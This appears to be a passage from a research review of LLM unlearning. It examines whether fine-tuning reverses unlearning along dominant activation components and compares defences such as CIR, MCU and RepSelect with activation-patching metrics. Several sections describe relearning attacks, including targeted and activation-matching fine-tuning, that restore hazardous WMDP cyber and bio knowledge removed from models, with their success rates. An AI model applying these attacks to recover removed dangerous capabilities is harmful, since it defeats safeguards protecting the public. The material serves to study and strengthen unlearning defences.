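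## Which directions in activation space return first

A reversal fraction for a whole layer combines thousands of directions, and relearning may restore some of them almost fully and others hardly at all. To measure the directions separately, Xiao and colleagues computed the principal components of the original model's MLP activations on forget-set text for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The first few components, called *dominant*, accounted for the great majority of the variance, and the many remaining ones are called *minor*.

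### Recovery along each component

For a component with direction v_k, they define

change ratio = |⟨h_u − h_o, v_k⟩| / Σⱼ |⟨h_u − h_o, v_j⟩|

recovery ratio = ⟨h_u − h_r, v_k⟩ / ⟨h_u − h_o, v_k⟩.

The change ratio is the component's share of the displacement that unlearning caused. The recovery ratio is the reversal fraction along that one component.

After gradient ascent, most of the change lay along the dominant components. Relearning restored those components most, often by more than 90%, and restored the minor components much less. The same pattern held after NPO, RMU and MLP breaking, and when the forget sets were cut to as little as a quarter of their size. It also held when Xiao and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices instead of the full matrices.

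The reversal fraction of a whole activation is the average of its components' recovery ratios, weighted by the squared displacement along each component. Suppose the dominant components hold 90% of the squared displacement and recover by 95%, while the minor ones hold 10% and recover by 3%. The overall reversal fraction is then 0.86, which is close to full reversal, even though the activation is still 31% as far from h_o as it was after unlearning. Almost all of that remaining distance lies along the minor components.

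The answers came back despite this remaining displacement. After gradient ascent and relearning, accuracy on the held-out WMDP-Cyber facts was 57.0%, compared with 57.6% in the original model. So either the damage along the minor components was too small to affect the answers, or the answers did not depend on those components.

### Why dominant components would return faster

Xiao and colleagues explain the pattern with a linear approximation. If the weights change only a little, the activations change roughly in proportion, and they can follow the movement along each component separately. Their first result is that the mean squared displacement caused by unlearning along a component is proportional to σ², the variance of the original activations along that component. The typical distance is therefore proportional to σ, so a component with a hundredth of the variance moves a tenth as far.

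However, that component has moved as far as the others relative to its normal spread. If this result holds, the high change ratios of the dominant components mostly reflect their larger scale and are not evidence that unlearning spares the minor components.

The second result concerns relearning. In the linear model, each step of relearning removes a fixed fraction of the displacement that remains along a component, and this fraction is proportional to σ². If it equals cσ² for some constant c, a share (1 − cσ²)^T of the displacement remains after T steps. For small fractions this is close to exp(−cσ²T), so

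recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T).

If cσ²T is 3 for a dominant component, its recovery is 95%. A component with a hundredth of the variance has an exponent of only 0.03 and recovers by 3%. It would need a hundred times as many steps to catch up:

| Variance along the component | T steps | 10T steps | 100T steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ² | 95% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| σ²/10 | 26% | 95% | nearly 100% |
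| σ²/100 | 3% | 26% | 95% |

The argument mainly assumes that the relearning data has the same dominant directions as the forget set, with similar variances along them. This is plausible in the held-out relearning test, where both parts of the data come from the same field, but less obvious for unrelated text. If unrelated text varied mainly along other directions, the components would return at different rates and perhaps in a different order.

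The linear approximation is only reasonable for small updates, so we can infer little from it about runs like Xu and colleagues' hundred requests of gradient ascent. The derivation also assumes that a training step on one input shifts the activations of every other input by about the same vector, however different the texts are. A model that behaved like this would struggle to forget one fact while keeping another. Xiao and colleagues present this assumption as a simplification that shows the main scaling, and they expect their conclusions to hold under moderate departures from it. Their analysis also keeps the step size constant, whereas common optimisers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight, which may narrow the differences in speed between directions.

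The assumption that relearning moves the activations towards h_o matters most for deciding between reversal and a new circuit. The proof assumes that they approach h_o exponentially and does not derive that endpoint from the relearning loss. The formula therefore predicts which directions return first if relearning reverses unlearning, but it is not evidence that relearning does reverse it.

The formula also implies that every component eventually recovers, but Xiao and colleagues add a separate argument for why minor components might not. Fine-tuning averages the gradients of a batch of examples. Gradients from texts on the same topic tend to point the same way along a dominant component, so they add up, but along a minor component they may point in different directions and mostly cancel.

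They express this through ρ, the share of a component's variance that texts on the same topic have in common. For a batch of B examples, the ratio of signal to noise is about

√(Bρ / (1 − ρ)).

With 16 examples, this is 12 if ρ is 0.9 and 0.4 if ρ is 0.01. Xiao and colleagues conclude that no amount of fine-tuning on related data can reliably reconstruct the minor components for held-out facts, but this follows only if ρ is practically zero. Otherwise, a weak but consistent signal would accumulate over many steps, because the noise partly averages out. Low variance alone does not make ρ small, since texts on one topic could agree closely along a direction in which activations hardly vary.

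### Dividing by very small changes

The recovery ratio is least reliable for the minor components because it divides by the displacement that unlearning caused, which is small for them. Suppose random differences between fine-tuning runs shift every coordinate by up to 0.05. If unlearning moved a dominant component by 10 and relearning restored 95% of that, the measured ratio would be between 0.945 and 0.955. If unlearning moved a minor component by 0.1 and relearning restored half of that, the measured ratio could be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the displacement were 0.01 and relearning again restored half, the range would be −4.5 to 5.5.

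Xiao and colleagues average the ratios over layers, and their appendix doesn't describe any handling of tiny denominators, such as discarding ratios when the displacement is below a minimum. A few extreme ratios could therefore skew the average. Repeating the experiment with other unlearning methods, forget-set sizes and LoRA doesn't remove this problem, because the repetitions use the same ratio.

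Even a perfectly measured low recovery ratio can have more than one explanation. Many steps of unlearning will shift minor components slightly by chance, in ways unrelated to the forgotten facts. Relearning the facts would not require reversing these shifts, so their recovery ratios would be near zero. A low ratio could also mean that relearning failed to restore a component that needed restoring.

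As with the reversal fraction, it would be safer to sum over inputs before dividing and to leave out components whose total displacement is below the noise floor. The contrast between dominant and minor components would probably remain, though perhaps with fewer minor components to compare.

### Damage to shared representations

Sondej and Yang explained the recovery of independent facts by suggesting that relearning repairs machinery the facts share. This may also explain why dominant components return faster. One training example changes a weight matrix by the outer product of two vectors, the activation a that enters the matrix and the gradient g that comes back from the loss. An update from fact A therefore changes the matrix's output for fact B in proportion to the dot product of the two facts' activations.

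Suppose each activation has a common part with squared length 9 and a specific part with squared length 1, and that the specific parts of A and B are at right angles. An unlearning update along A's activation that lowers A's output by 10 units also lowers B's by 9. A later training step of the same size along B's activation raises A's output by 9 units, which restores 90% of A's loss without using any information about A. If the unlearning update had used only A's specific part, it would not have changed B's output, and training on B would have had nothing to repair. But that update would have lowered A's output by only 1 unit, so unlearning would have needed a much larger step.

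Sondej and Yang's method, collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), follows this logic. It removes the mean and the top principal components from the activations and the gradients before computing each update. They chose 24 components for the activations and 36 for the gradients.

#### The 0.1% threshold

To connect shared damage with recovery, Sondej and Yang ran unlearning 50 times, following each run with the same fine-tuning attack. They recorded each run's WMDP accuracy when the loss on retain-set text had risen 0.1% above its initial value, then continued unlearning. Fine-tuning usually restored the accuracy lost after that threshold, but none of the accuracy lost before it. Deeb and Roger had allowed the retain loss to rise by 5%, which would help explain why their models recovered so much.

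Sondej and Yang found the threshold by trial and error on these runs, as the highest value at which the pattern held, so other models and datasets may need a different one. The disruptive phase also always came second, so fine-tuning might simply undo recent changes more easily than early ones. In *RepSelect*, a follow-up to CIR, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) found that longer unlearning made models forget more but resist relearning less, and they suspect that later updates are less robust. An experiment that began with disruptive updates and then switched to selective ones could test whether disruption or recency explains the pattern.

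#### Longer activations

The choice of unlearning loss can also make damage look deeper than it is. Sondej and Yang observed that methods based on cosine similarity, such as circuit breaking, tend to lengthen the activations. Suppose the original activation h_o has length 10. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 99.5 lowers the cosine to 0.1 and raises the norm ratio to 10, but leaves the original content intact. When the next block rescales its input to a standard length, that content shrinks to a tenth of its former size, which may be enough to change the model's answer.

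Relearning could restore the answer by shrinking the added vector, without rebuilding anything. In Sondej and Yang's comparison, a dot-product loss, which doesn't reward adding such a vector, disrupted the model much less for the same amount of unlearning.

#### How much the directions are shared

If dominant directions are easy to restore because other text uses them, they should also carry much of the variation in that text. Sondej and colleagues tested this with WMDP's biology questions. The top 50 principal components of the forget-set activations accounted for 36.4% of the variance on retain-set text in Llama-3.1-8B and 30.5% in Qwen3.5-9B. When they translated the components into words through the model's output layer, the top ones corresponded to broad terms such as "virus" and common words such as "the". Lower ones responded to narrow technical phrases.

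This could explain why even unrelated text eventually restored much of the lost accuracy in Xu and colleagues' experiments. But Sondej and colleagues go too far in describing the top directions as not specific to the forget set at all. Forget-set activations varied about four times as much as retain-set activations along the top components, and only 1.3 to 1.4 times as much along the lowest components Sondej and colleagues examined. The top directions, though widely shared, therefore distinguish the forget set more strongly than the lowest ones do. PCA on the forget set partly guarantees this, because it selects directions with high forget-set variance.

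The RepSelect method reduces the top components of the weight gradients instead of removing them. It worked better when these components were computed on the retain set and the strongest ones were reduced more sharply. Both changes were made together, so the improvement can't be attributed to either one alone, but it is consistent with the idea that overlap with other text matters more than high variance on the forget set.

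### Directing unlearning at minor components

Recovery ratios alone can't establish that dominant components make unlearning fragile, because those components also move further and are easier to measure. Xiao and colleagues therefore changed which components unlearning targets and checked whether the facts became harder to recover. Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the mean and the top K components from the current and original activations before computing the unlearning loss. Only changes in the remaining directions can then lower the loss. They tried K up to 64 in a model whose MLP outputs have 4,096 dimensions.

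They combined this with MLP breaking and CIR, and measured how much relearning raised accuracy on held-out WMDP-Cyber facts. Accuracy rose 5.7 points when they excluded the top components from the loss, and 17.0 points when they excluded none. As controls, they excluded the same number of components from the middle of the ranking, or the same number of random directions, and accuracy rose 17.4 and 17.7 points respectively.

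This is stronger evidence than the correlation between variance and recovery, because the experimenters chose which directions to exclude. The control also shows that the gain in durability depends on which directions are excluded, not only on how many.

However, the gaps between scores before and after relearning exaggerate MCU's benefit. Before relearning, the MCU model scored 25.9%, while the two controls scored 19.6% and 19.9%. Guessing among four answers gives 25%, so the controls could gain about five points by returning to guessing, without recovering any facts. After relearning, the MCU model scored 31.6% and the controls about 37%. MCU therefore cut the recovery by roughly half when measured from 25%, compared with about two thirds when measured from each model's score before relearning.

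A comparison at nearly equal starting points supports the smaller estimate. Xiao and colleagues stopped unlearning when models with and without MCU had reached similar accuracy:

| Dataset | Method | Unlearning steps | Before relearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | CIR | 96 | 23.6% | 38.9% |
| WMDP-Cyber | CIR and MCU | 208 | 23.9% | 32.6% |
| WMDP-Bio | CIR | 154 | 23.2% | 29.6% |
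| WMDP-Bio | CIR and MCU | 231 | 22.8% | 25.4% |

MCU still reduced accuracy after relearning by 6.3 points on cybersecurity and 4.2 on biology. It also needed more steps to reach the same level of forgetting, as expected if each minor component contributes little to the answers.

Fine-tuning may produce some of the remaining recovery by teaching the model how to guess rather than by restoring hidden knowledge. Sondej and Yang found that the correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the WMDP-Cyber questions on which fine-tuning raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the others.

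#### What the control leaves open

The control matched the number of excluded directions but not their variance. On average, 64 random directions out of 4,096 account for about 1.6% of the variance, so excluding them barely changes the loss. The top components account for most of the variance. MCU could therefore work partly because it changes the size or direction of the updates, regardless of how quickly the excluded components recover. Excluding enough middle components to remove the same variance would be a stricter control.

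Excluding the dominant components from the loss was also ineffective without CIR. Accuracy after relearning on WMDP-Cyber fell by only 3.8 points when Xiao and colleagues added MCU to plain MLP breaking, and by 0.7 points when they added it to RMU. This need not contradict their explanation, because weight updates can still change components that are excluded from the loss, whereas CIR filters the updates themselves.

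Excluding the mean also matters. When MCU excluded the top components but not the mean, accuracy on WMDP-Bio after relearning was 35.4%, worse than the 29.7% with CIR alone and the 26.4% with full MCU. A shift in the mean affects every input, so any relearning example might help reverse it. PCA subtracts the mean, so its high-variance components may not capture this shift.

Avoiding dominant components is evidently not the only way to make unlearning resist relearning. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which doesn't refer to components, trains the model so that small changes to its weights do not undo the unlearning. Combined with MLP breaking and CIR, it left a gap of 2.3 points on WMDP-Cyber and 28.5% accuracy after relearning, both better than MCU's results. MCU did better on WMDP-Bio and on a dataset of historical dates.

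These results fit reversal better than the idea that fine-tuning readily builds a new circuit. If fine-tuning usually bypassed the damage, the location of that damage should have mattered less. But a bypass also needs surviving information, and MCU may have destroyed more of what was specific to each fact. In that case, fine-tuning on the other facts could not have restored the answers, either by reversal or through a new circuit.

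### Attacks aimed at particular directions

Ordinary fine-tuning might neglect minor components only because dominant ones offer faster progress. If so, an attacker who concentrated on the minor components would do better. Sondej and colleagues first simulated an ordinary attack with 50 steps of fine-tuning and compared its weight changes with those of several unlearning methods. They measured how much of the change within the components they analysed fell in the top 50. The share was 34% for the attack, 33% to 41% for the older unlearning methods and about 6% for RepSelect.

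This overlap makes reversal possible but doesn't establish it, because two weight changes can lie in the same 50 directions and still be at right angles or point the same way. A signed reversal fraction for the weights would show whether fine-tuning moves them back.

They then tested an attacker who knew how RepSelect worked and damped the top components of each fine-tuning update, which left mainly low-variance directions. On biology questions, the RepSelect version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.017 per token before any attack. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 0.033, while the targeted attack raised it only to 0.023. The targeted attack was also weaker than ordinary fine-tuning in the other three settings.

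So low-variance directions seem hard to restore even when an attack targets them, as the argument about conflicting gradients predicts. Alternatively, damping the strongest components may have made the attack's updates too small or too noisy to work. Testing the targeted attack over a range of learning rates would help rule this out.

Xiao and colleagues tried a different approach and trained the activations to return. Their attacker has a copy of the original model and fine-tunes the unlearned one to match its MLP activations on some of the forgotten facts. The loss is the mean squared difference between the two sets of activations, with no term for the correct answer. They then tested the model on the other facts:

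| Unlearning method | WMDP-Cyber, before and after | WMDP-Bio, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 25.2% → 58.6% | 35.1% → 64.7% |
| MLP breaking and CIR | 19.1% → 35.8% | 20.5% → 31.8% |
| MLP breaking, CIR and MCU | 25.8% → 28.7% | 23.9% → 28.0% |

The original model scored 57.6% on WMDP-Cyber and 64.0% on WMDP-Bio, so the attack fully restored the accuracy lost to gradient ascent. Training the model to return to its original activations on one set of facts was enough to bring back its answers about another set. This directly supports the claim that reversing unlearning's changes to the activations can recover the lost answers. However, the attack also changes the weights, and ordinary relearning has no access to the original activations, so it might recover the same answers through different internal changes.

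## Transplanting activations between models

Similarity scores measure how far apart two activations are, but not whether the difference affects the answer. *Activation patching* tests this by copying an activation from one run into another. Usually, both runs use the same model with different inputs, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Spain is". For studying unlearning, giving two models the same input is more useful. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced this version, called cross-model activation patching, to explain why fine-tuned variants of Llama-7B were better at tracking entities in a text. Copying the outputs of one group of attention heads from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B raised its performance to their level.

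Call the model that supplies the activation the *donor* and the model that receives it the *recipient*. The procedure is:

1. Run the donor on a question and save its activation at one layer and token position.
2. Run the recipient on exactly the same tokens, up to that layer.
3. Replace the recipient's activation at that position with the donor's.
4. Let the recipient's remaining layers finish, and record the probability of the correct answer.
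5. Compare it with the probability without the replacement, then repeat for other layers.

Suppose the original activation is (3, 4, 0) and the recipient's later layers use only the second coordinate. By cosine similarity, (3, 0, 0) is much closer to the original than (3, 4, 40). But if we ignore the rescaling between layers, patching in (3, 4, 40) preserves the answer, while (3, 0, 0) destroys it.

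*Weight Patching* (2026) describes patching activations between models as a test of sufficiency. If the recipient gives the answer after the patch, the donor's activation was enough to produce it in that recipient. The test doesn't show how the donor computed the activation, so two different circuits that produce the same vector will give the same result. The result also depends on the layer, because patching the last one mostly reproduces the donor's own answer.

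### From the original model into the unlearned one

An early application to unlearning came from Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They made Llama2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B unlearn well-known concepts such as Harry Potter, using gradient difference and direct preference optimization. An MLP's output is a sum of vectors stored in its weights, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the input:

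MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ.

If the facts are stored in the vectors v, unlearning could change those vectors or change the coefficients m that select them. Hong and colleagues restored one or the other to its original value, five consecutive layers at a time. They also tried restoring the attention outputs. Their knowledge recovery score is

1 − (error after restoration) / (error before restoration),

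where the error is the mean squared difference between the model's word scores and the original model's.

Restoring the vectors had almost no effect, with a score below 0.001 at every depth. Restoring the coefficients in just the last two or three layers gave a score of 0.8 or more, and restoring both the coefficients and the attention outputs gave a peak score above 0.9. Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning leaves the stored knowledge in place and changes how the model retrieves it.

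But the restored coefficients came from the original model, which can produce the answers. Copying them into the last layers also copies much of what determines that model's next word. The answers could therefore return even if the unlearned model could no longer compute the right coefficients at all. The experiment is good evidence about where the change in behaviour takes effect, but much weaker evidence that the unlearned model still stores the facts.

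*Suppression or Deletion* copied information in the same direction between image classifiers. Its vision transformers, pretrained on a large image collection, had learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and then unlearned one of them, birds. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, identified the features that respond mainly to birds. For each of these features, the intervention replaced the unlearned value h_u with

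h_u + α(h_o − h_u),

where h_o is the original model's value for the same picture. Setting α to 1 would restore the original value, but the experiments used 10. A feature with a value of 2 in the original model and 1 in the unlearned one would therefore become 11, which is far beyond a restoration.

After training on random labels, for example, a model recognised no birds, and the intervention raised its accuracy to 100% at each of the three layers tested. The paper concludes that most of the twelve methods only suppress the class. But a model retrained from the pretrained checkpoint without any of the CIFAR-10 birds also went from 0% to between 96% and nearly 100%. The paper plausibly attributes this to features inherited from pretraining. Even so, a high restoration rate isn't evidence of failed unlearning, because the retrained model, which is the ideal outcome in this experiment, scores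 almost as high.

A low rate is ambiguous as well. The intervention never restored the class after EU-K, a method that resets some of the layers, and the paper calls this effective deletion. But if the reset layers come after the patched one, they may be unable to use features as the old model encoded them.

### The Unlearning Depth Score

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) reverses the direction by copying the unlearned model's activations into the original model, which can still use them. If an activation carries the facts, the original model should keep giving the right answer. Otherwise, that answer should become less likely.

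They split each TOFU answer into a prefix and a fact, such as "Ji-Yeon Park was born in" and "Seoul, South Korea". They give every model the whole correct text and measure the average log-probability of the fact's tokens. They patch the full residual stream in two stages, but only at the positions where the model predicts those tokens.

**Stage one** uses the retrained model as the donor. Its activations lack the facts, so the log-probability drops by some amount Δ₁ at each layer. Layers where Δ₁ exceeds 0.05 count as encoding the fact, and Lee and colleagues ignore the others. **Stage two** repeats this with the unlearned model as the donor, which gives a drop Δ₂. For each remaining layer,

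layer ratio = Δ₂ / Δ₁, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

A ratio of 0 means that the unlearned model's activation works as well as the original's. A ratio of 1 means that it is no more useful than the activation of a model that never saw the fact. The Unlearning Depth Score (UDS) for a fact is the weighted average

UDS = Σ(Δ₁ × layer ratio) / ΣΔ₁,

and the score for a model is the average over all facts. Here is a made-up example with two layers:

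| Layer | Δ₁ (retrained donor) | Δ₂ (unlearned donor) | Layer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Later | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.8 |

The score is (1.0 × 0.2 + 3.0 × 0.8) / 4.0 = 0.65. The later layer has three times the weight, so the score is well above the plain average of 0.5. Unlike the total, the individual ratios suggest that the unlearned model starts computing the answer as before but loses most of it in later layers.

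To check the measure, Lee and colleagues scored models fine-tuned with only part of the forget set left out. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the score was 0.153 when a tenth was left out and 0.496 when half was. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters gave similar results. A sound measure should behave this way, since the score should be near 1 for the missing facts and near 0 for the rest.

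However, the weights are larger toward the end of the network. In one published example, Δ₁ rises from 0.053 at layer 7 to 1.713 at layer 15, the last layer. The depth score therefore gives the most weight to the layer where it is almost a measure of output. The ratios in the middle layers are more useful than the total for deciding whether relearning restores internal activations.

### What makes a metric robust

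Lee and colleagues compared the depth score with 19 other metrics on TOFU, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They measured each metric's *faithfulness* by how well it separated 30 models trained with the forget set from 30 trained without it. They scored this as an AUROC, where 0.5 is chance level.

For *robustness*, they began with 150 unlearned models produced by eight methods. They kept those with at least 80% of the original model's general ability that the metric in question classed as unlearned, so each metric had its own subset. They then either rounded the weights to four bits, which is called quantization, or relearned for one epoch on the forget set. With 400 questions and 32 per batch, an epoch is only about 13 steps. The table gives some of the results:

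| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness to quantization | Robustness to relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 |
| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 |
| ROUGE | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 |
| Fisher information | 0.712 | 0.583 | 0.946 |
| CKA | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 |

The truth ratio compares the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers. ROUGE measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's answer. The logit lens converts a middle-layer activation directly into word scores, as though it came from the last layer.

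The last column is easy to misunderstand. Let D_u be the change in a metric when the unlearned model relearns, and D_t the change when the retrained model trains on the same data. Then

R = 1 − |D_u − D_t| / (|D_u| + |D_t|).

R is 1 when the two changes are equal, and 0 when they have opposite signs or only one model changes. So a metric scores high by changing as much in the unlearned model as in a model learning the facts for the first time, not by staying constant.

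Suppose unlearning only suppressed some facts, and relearning restores nearly all of them. An accurate measure of knowledge might rise by 0.8 in this model and by 0.1 in the retrained one, so R = 1 − 0.7/0.9 = 0.22. A measure that failed to detect the restored facts and rose by 0.1 in both models would get a perfect score of R = 1.

This makes sense if the metric is meant to certify erasure. The test includes only models that the metric has already classed as unlearned, so if they quickly recover the facts, the metric misclassified them. But a metric for tracking the return of knowledge has to register the same difference that R penalises. Lee and colleagues attribute ROUGE's low figure to residual knowledge, which lets unlearned models recover their answers far faster than the retrained model learns them, and researchers studying relearning want to measure that recovery.

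CKA's relearning score of 0.013 therefore doesn't by itself rule out using CKA to follow relearning, and its poor faithfulness is a more serious problem. Lee and colleagues explain the score by saying that even brief fine-tuning shifts the overall geometry of the activations. But if it shifted the unlearned and retrained models' scores equally, R would be high. The rescaling of CKA may also have contributed. Their version measures how much closer the unlearned model is to the retrained one than the original model was, as a fraction of the original gap, and sets negative values to zero. If unlearning moved most models away from the retrained one, their scores would be zero. Relearning would then change the retrained model's score but not theirs, so R would be close to 0. Quantization would change almost nothing, which would also fit CKA's quantization score of 0.997, the highest of the 20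 metrics.

### Shifted activations and lost knowledge

Lee and colleagues argue that CKA separates the two groups of models poorly because unlearning can rearrange activations without removing knowledge. They illustrate a similar failure of the logit lens with a model trained to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answers. The fact in question was an author's genre, "historical fiction". The table gives the layer ratio according to each method:

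| Layer | Logit lens | Patching |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 9 | 1.000 | 0.113 |
| 11 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| 13 | 1.000 | 0.230 |
| 15 (last) | 0.254 | 0.254 |

When Lee and colleagues put the unlearned model's layer-13 activation into the original model, the fact kept about 74% of its usual probability per token, compared with 27% for the retrained model's activation. The logit lens had not detected the fact in layers 7 to 13 of the unlearned model. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning had rotated or distorted the activations, so the lens's fixed conversion into words no longer worked, but the original model's remaining layers could still process them.

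The raw logit lens figures also seem misleading. At layer 13, the fact's log-probability was 2.465 lower in the unlearned model than in the original, but only 0.926 lower in the retrained model. If the lens measured knowledge correctly, the unlearned model would contain less information about the author's genre than the retrained model, which was never trained on the author. Cosine similarity or the reversal fraction could be misleading in the same way after relearning.

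Patching can also overestimate erasure. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a research note from 2024, found that the norms of an RMU model's activations on hazardous prompts jump at layer 8, where RMU had trained them towards a large random vector. Patching in such a vector could disrupt the original model even if the vector still carried the facts. The depth score limits each ratio to 1, so it can't distinguish an activation that lacks the facts from one that disrupts the recipient model. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't detect this excess disruption. One could check whether the patch also makes ordinary words less likely, even when predicting them requires no knowledge of the forget set.

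#### The position of the patch

The token position also affects the result. Lee and colleagues examined a model trained to answer forget-set questions with "I don't know", this time by ordinary fine-tuning on that reply. The average score was 0.624 for yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 for every other type. They suggest that "I don't know" negates a yes-or-no answer and so changes deeper layers, but does not negate a name or a book title.

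The positions the researchers patched may explain the difference more simply. In a yes-or-no question, the fact is the first word of the answer, where the model has learned to begin its refusal. For a name, the researchers supply a prefix such as "The author's full name is", so the model is already past the point where it would refuse, and its activations may be close to the original ones. If so, a study of relearning that patched only after the prefix would find little change for relearning to reverse, even if relearning had reversed a large change at the start of the answer.

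### A recipient that never learned the facts

A further difficulty with using the original model as the recipient is that it contains the facts and may supply them itself. If the patch leaves that knowledge available, its success doesn't establish that the transplanted activation carried the answer. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to earlier patching experiments.

Kim and colleagues therefore used a retrained model as the recipient. The donor was a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned on all of TOFU, and the recipient was trained without the forget set, which covers 5% of TOFU's fictional authors. For each token of a forget-set answer, both models received the question and the correct answer up to that token. The researchers then replaced the recipient's activation at the final position with the donor's. Without the transplant, the recipient predicted 61% of the answer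 tokens correctly, since many of them are ordinary words or follow from the context. With the transplant, it predicted all of them correctly.

A transplant at the last layer would succeed almost automatically, so the perfect score is less informative than the depth at which transplants begin to work. For each token, Kim and colleagues found the earliest layer at which the transplant succeeds and continues to succeed at every later layer. They call the computation before this boundary *formation* and the rest *readout*. The boundary varied widely between tokens, but for many it lay well before the output. For those tokens, a model that had never learned the facts could complete the readout, so the later layers must rely on general abilities.

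If relearning restores the activation at the boundary, ordinary later layers can turn it into the answer without new circuits. A model whose activation there stays displaced needs later layers that can use the changed activation, or another route to the answer.

#### Does the objection apply to the depth score?

Lee and colleagues patch only the positions that predict the fact, so the original model's later layers can still attend to its own activations for the question, which names or describes the author. When the patch is early in the network, the later layers can rebuild the answer almost completely from those activations. At layer 7 in the "historical fiction" example, the fact kept about 95% of its usual probability even when the patched activation came from the retrained model.

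Stage one controls for much of this by excluding layers where the original model can almost entirely make up for a missing fact. In the remaining layers, the original model's own contribution should help the retrained and unlearned donors about equally. A Δ₂ well below Δ₁ is therefore evidence that the unlearned model's activation contains something useful that the retrained model's lacks.

But the activation could contain a clue to the fact instead of the fact itself. Suppose an unlearned model still identifies an author in its middle layers but has lost the later step that connects her with Seoul. If we put its middle-layer activation into the original model, that model can perform the missing step and answer correctly. The layer ratio would be close to 0 even though the unlearned model could no longer complete the fact. So a low ratio means that the original model can recover the fact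 from the activation, not necessarily that the activation already contains it. Putting the same activation into the retrained model would help distinguish the two cases, because that model also lacks the connection.

Kim and colleagues used their result to design an unlearning method, also called TULIP. It estimates the boundary for each token with the logit lens, then trains the activation there to be at right angles to the output vector of the answer word. On WMDP's biology questions, this lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 64.7% to 37.0%, a larger drop than with any of five other methods. Kim and colleagues also tested the method with paraphrased questions and quantization, but those tests don't show how it would hold up under fine-tuning.

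In the "historical fiction" example, Lee and colleagues found that a fact survived in a form that the logit lens couldn't detect. TULIP's loss removes the direction that the lens reads, so a fact could also survive TULIP's unlearning undetected. Patching TULIP's unlearned activations into the original and retrained models would show whether it does. If the fact survives, relearning might only need to restore the link between the activation and a single output direction.

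### Patching a relearned model

The same method can test whether relearning reverses unlearning. For each layer and each held-out fact, one would put the unlearned model's activation into the original model and record the drop in the fact's log-probability, then do the same with the relearned model's activation. If Δ_u and Δ_r are the two drops, a natural measure of return is

1 − Δ_r / Δ_u.

For example, if Δ_u = 2.0 and Δ_r = 0.3, relearning has restored 85% of what the original model needs from that layer. Unlike the reversal fraction, this measure ignores displacement that has no effect on the answer. Both measures should exclude layers where unlearning had hardly any effect.

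Other combinations of donor and recipient would help to separate the explanations. The table gives the expected results for a patch in the middle layers:

| Donor | Recipient | If relearning reversed the displacement | If relearning built a new circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relearned | Original | The answer survives | The answer becomes less likely, unless the original model supplies it |
| Relearned | Retrained | The answer appears from about the same layer as with the original donor | The answer appears only in later layers, if the circuit writes it in a new form until then |
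| Unlearned | Relearned | The answer disappears | The answer may survive, because later layers can use the displaced activation or bypass it |

These predictions could fail if a new circuit in the early layers wrote its result in the old form, because every later activation would look restored. Relearning would then have reversed the displacement in the later layers without restoring the original computation before them. Testing every layer would help to find where the change begins, and patching attention and MLP outputs separately would narrow it down further. Lee and colleagues found that patching the full residual stream had the largest effect, but a change in the stream can come from any earlier component.

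One could also split the relearning movement into two parts and patch each into the relearned model separately. Suppose the original, unlearned and relearned activations are h_o = (3, 4, 0), h_u = (3, 0, 0) and h_r = (3, 3.6, 4). Adding only the part of the movement along the old displacement to h_u gives (3, 3.6, 0), and adding only the sideways part gives (3, 0, 4). If patching in (3, 3.6, 0) preserves the answer and (3, 0, 4) doesn't, the recovered answer depends on the return along the old line. If only (3, 0, 4) preserves it, the answer depends on the new direction, even though the reversal fraction is 0.9. This would directly test the cases in which the similarity scores disagree.

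#### Controls

A retrained model fine-tuned on the same relearning data should also serve as a donor, to show how much of the improvement comes from new training. Patching in an activation from a question about a different author tests whether the original patch carries a specific fact. If this also makes "Seoul" more likely, the patch is probably transferring a general tendency to name a place.

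Many models have no retrained counterpart, but a weaker version of the depth score is still possible. When Lee and colleagues left out stage one and averaged Δ₂ over all layers and facts, they ranked the 150 unlearned models almost exactly as the full score did (rank correlation 0.994). This is good enough for comparing models, but it can't show how much of the answer the recipient supplied itself, which matters more when studying a particular layer.

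A transplant may also fail because the two models encode the same information differently. *Lost but not erased* faced this problem when it exchanged whole layers between speech models. After each exchange, it trained the first and last fully connected parts of the transplanted layers for 2,000 steps to compensate for rotations and shifts between the models' representations. This training used speech in the later language, so it didn't retrain the forgotten one. An activation-patching study could similarly fit a small conversion between models on retain-set text. Comparing results with and without the conversion would be important, because a relearned model that carries the facts in a rotated form has not returned to the original activations.

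#### What researchers have tried so far

Lee and colleagues patched relearned models to recalculate the depth score after relearning. But they used the results to test the metric's robustness, and reported changes in whole-model scores without a breakdown by layer. They also relearned on the full forget set, which contained the facts they then tested. The published figures therefore don't show which layers the facts returned in, or how much of their return was more than new learning. Nobody appears to have published the full comparison, with held-out facts and with the relearned model as both donor and recipient.

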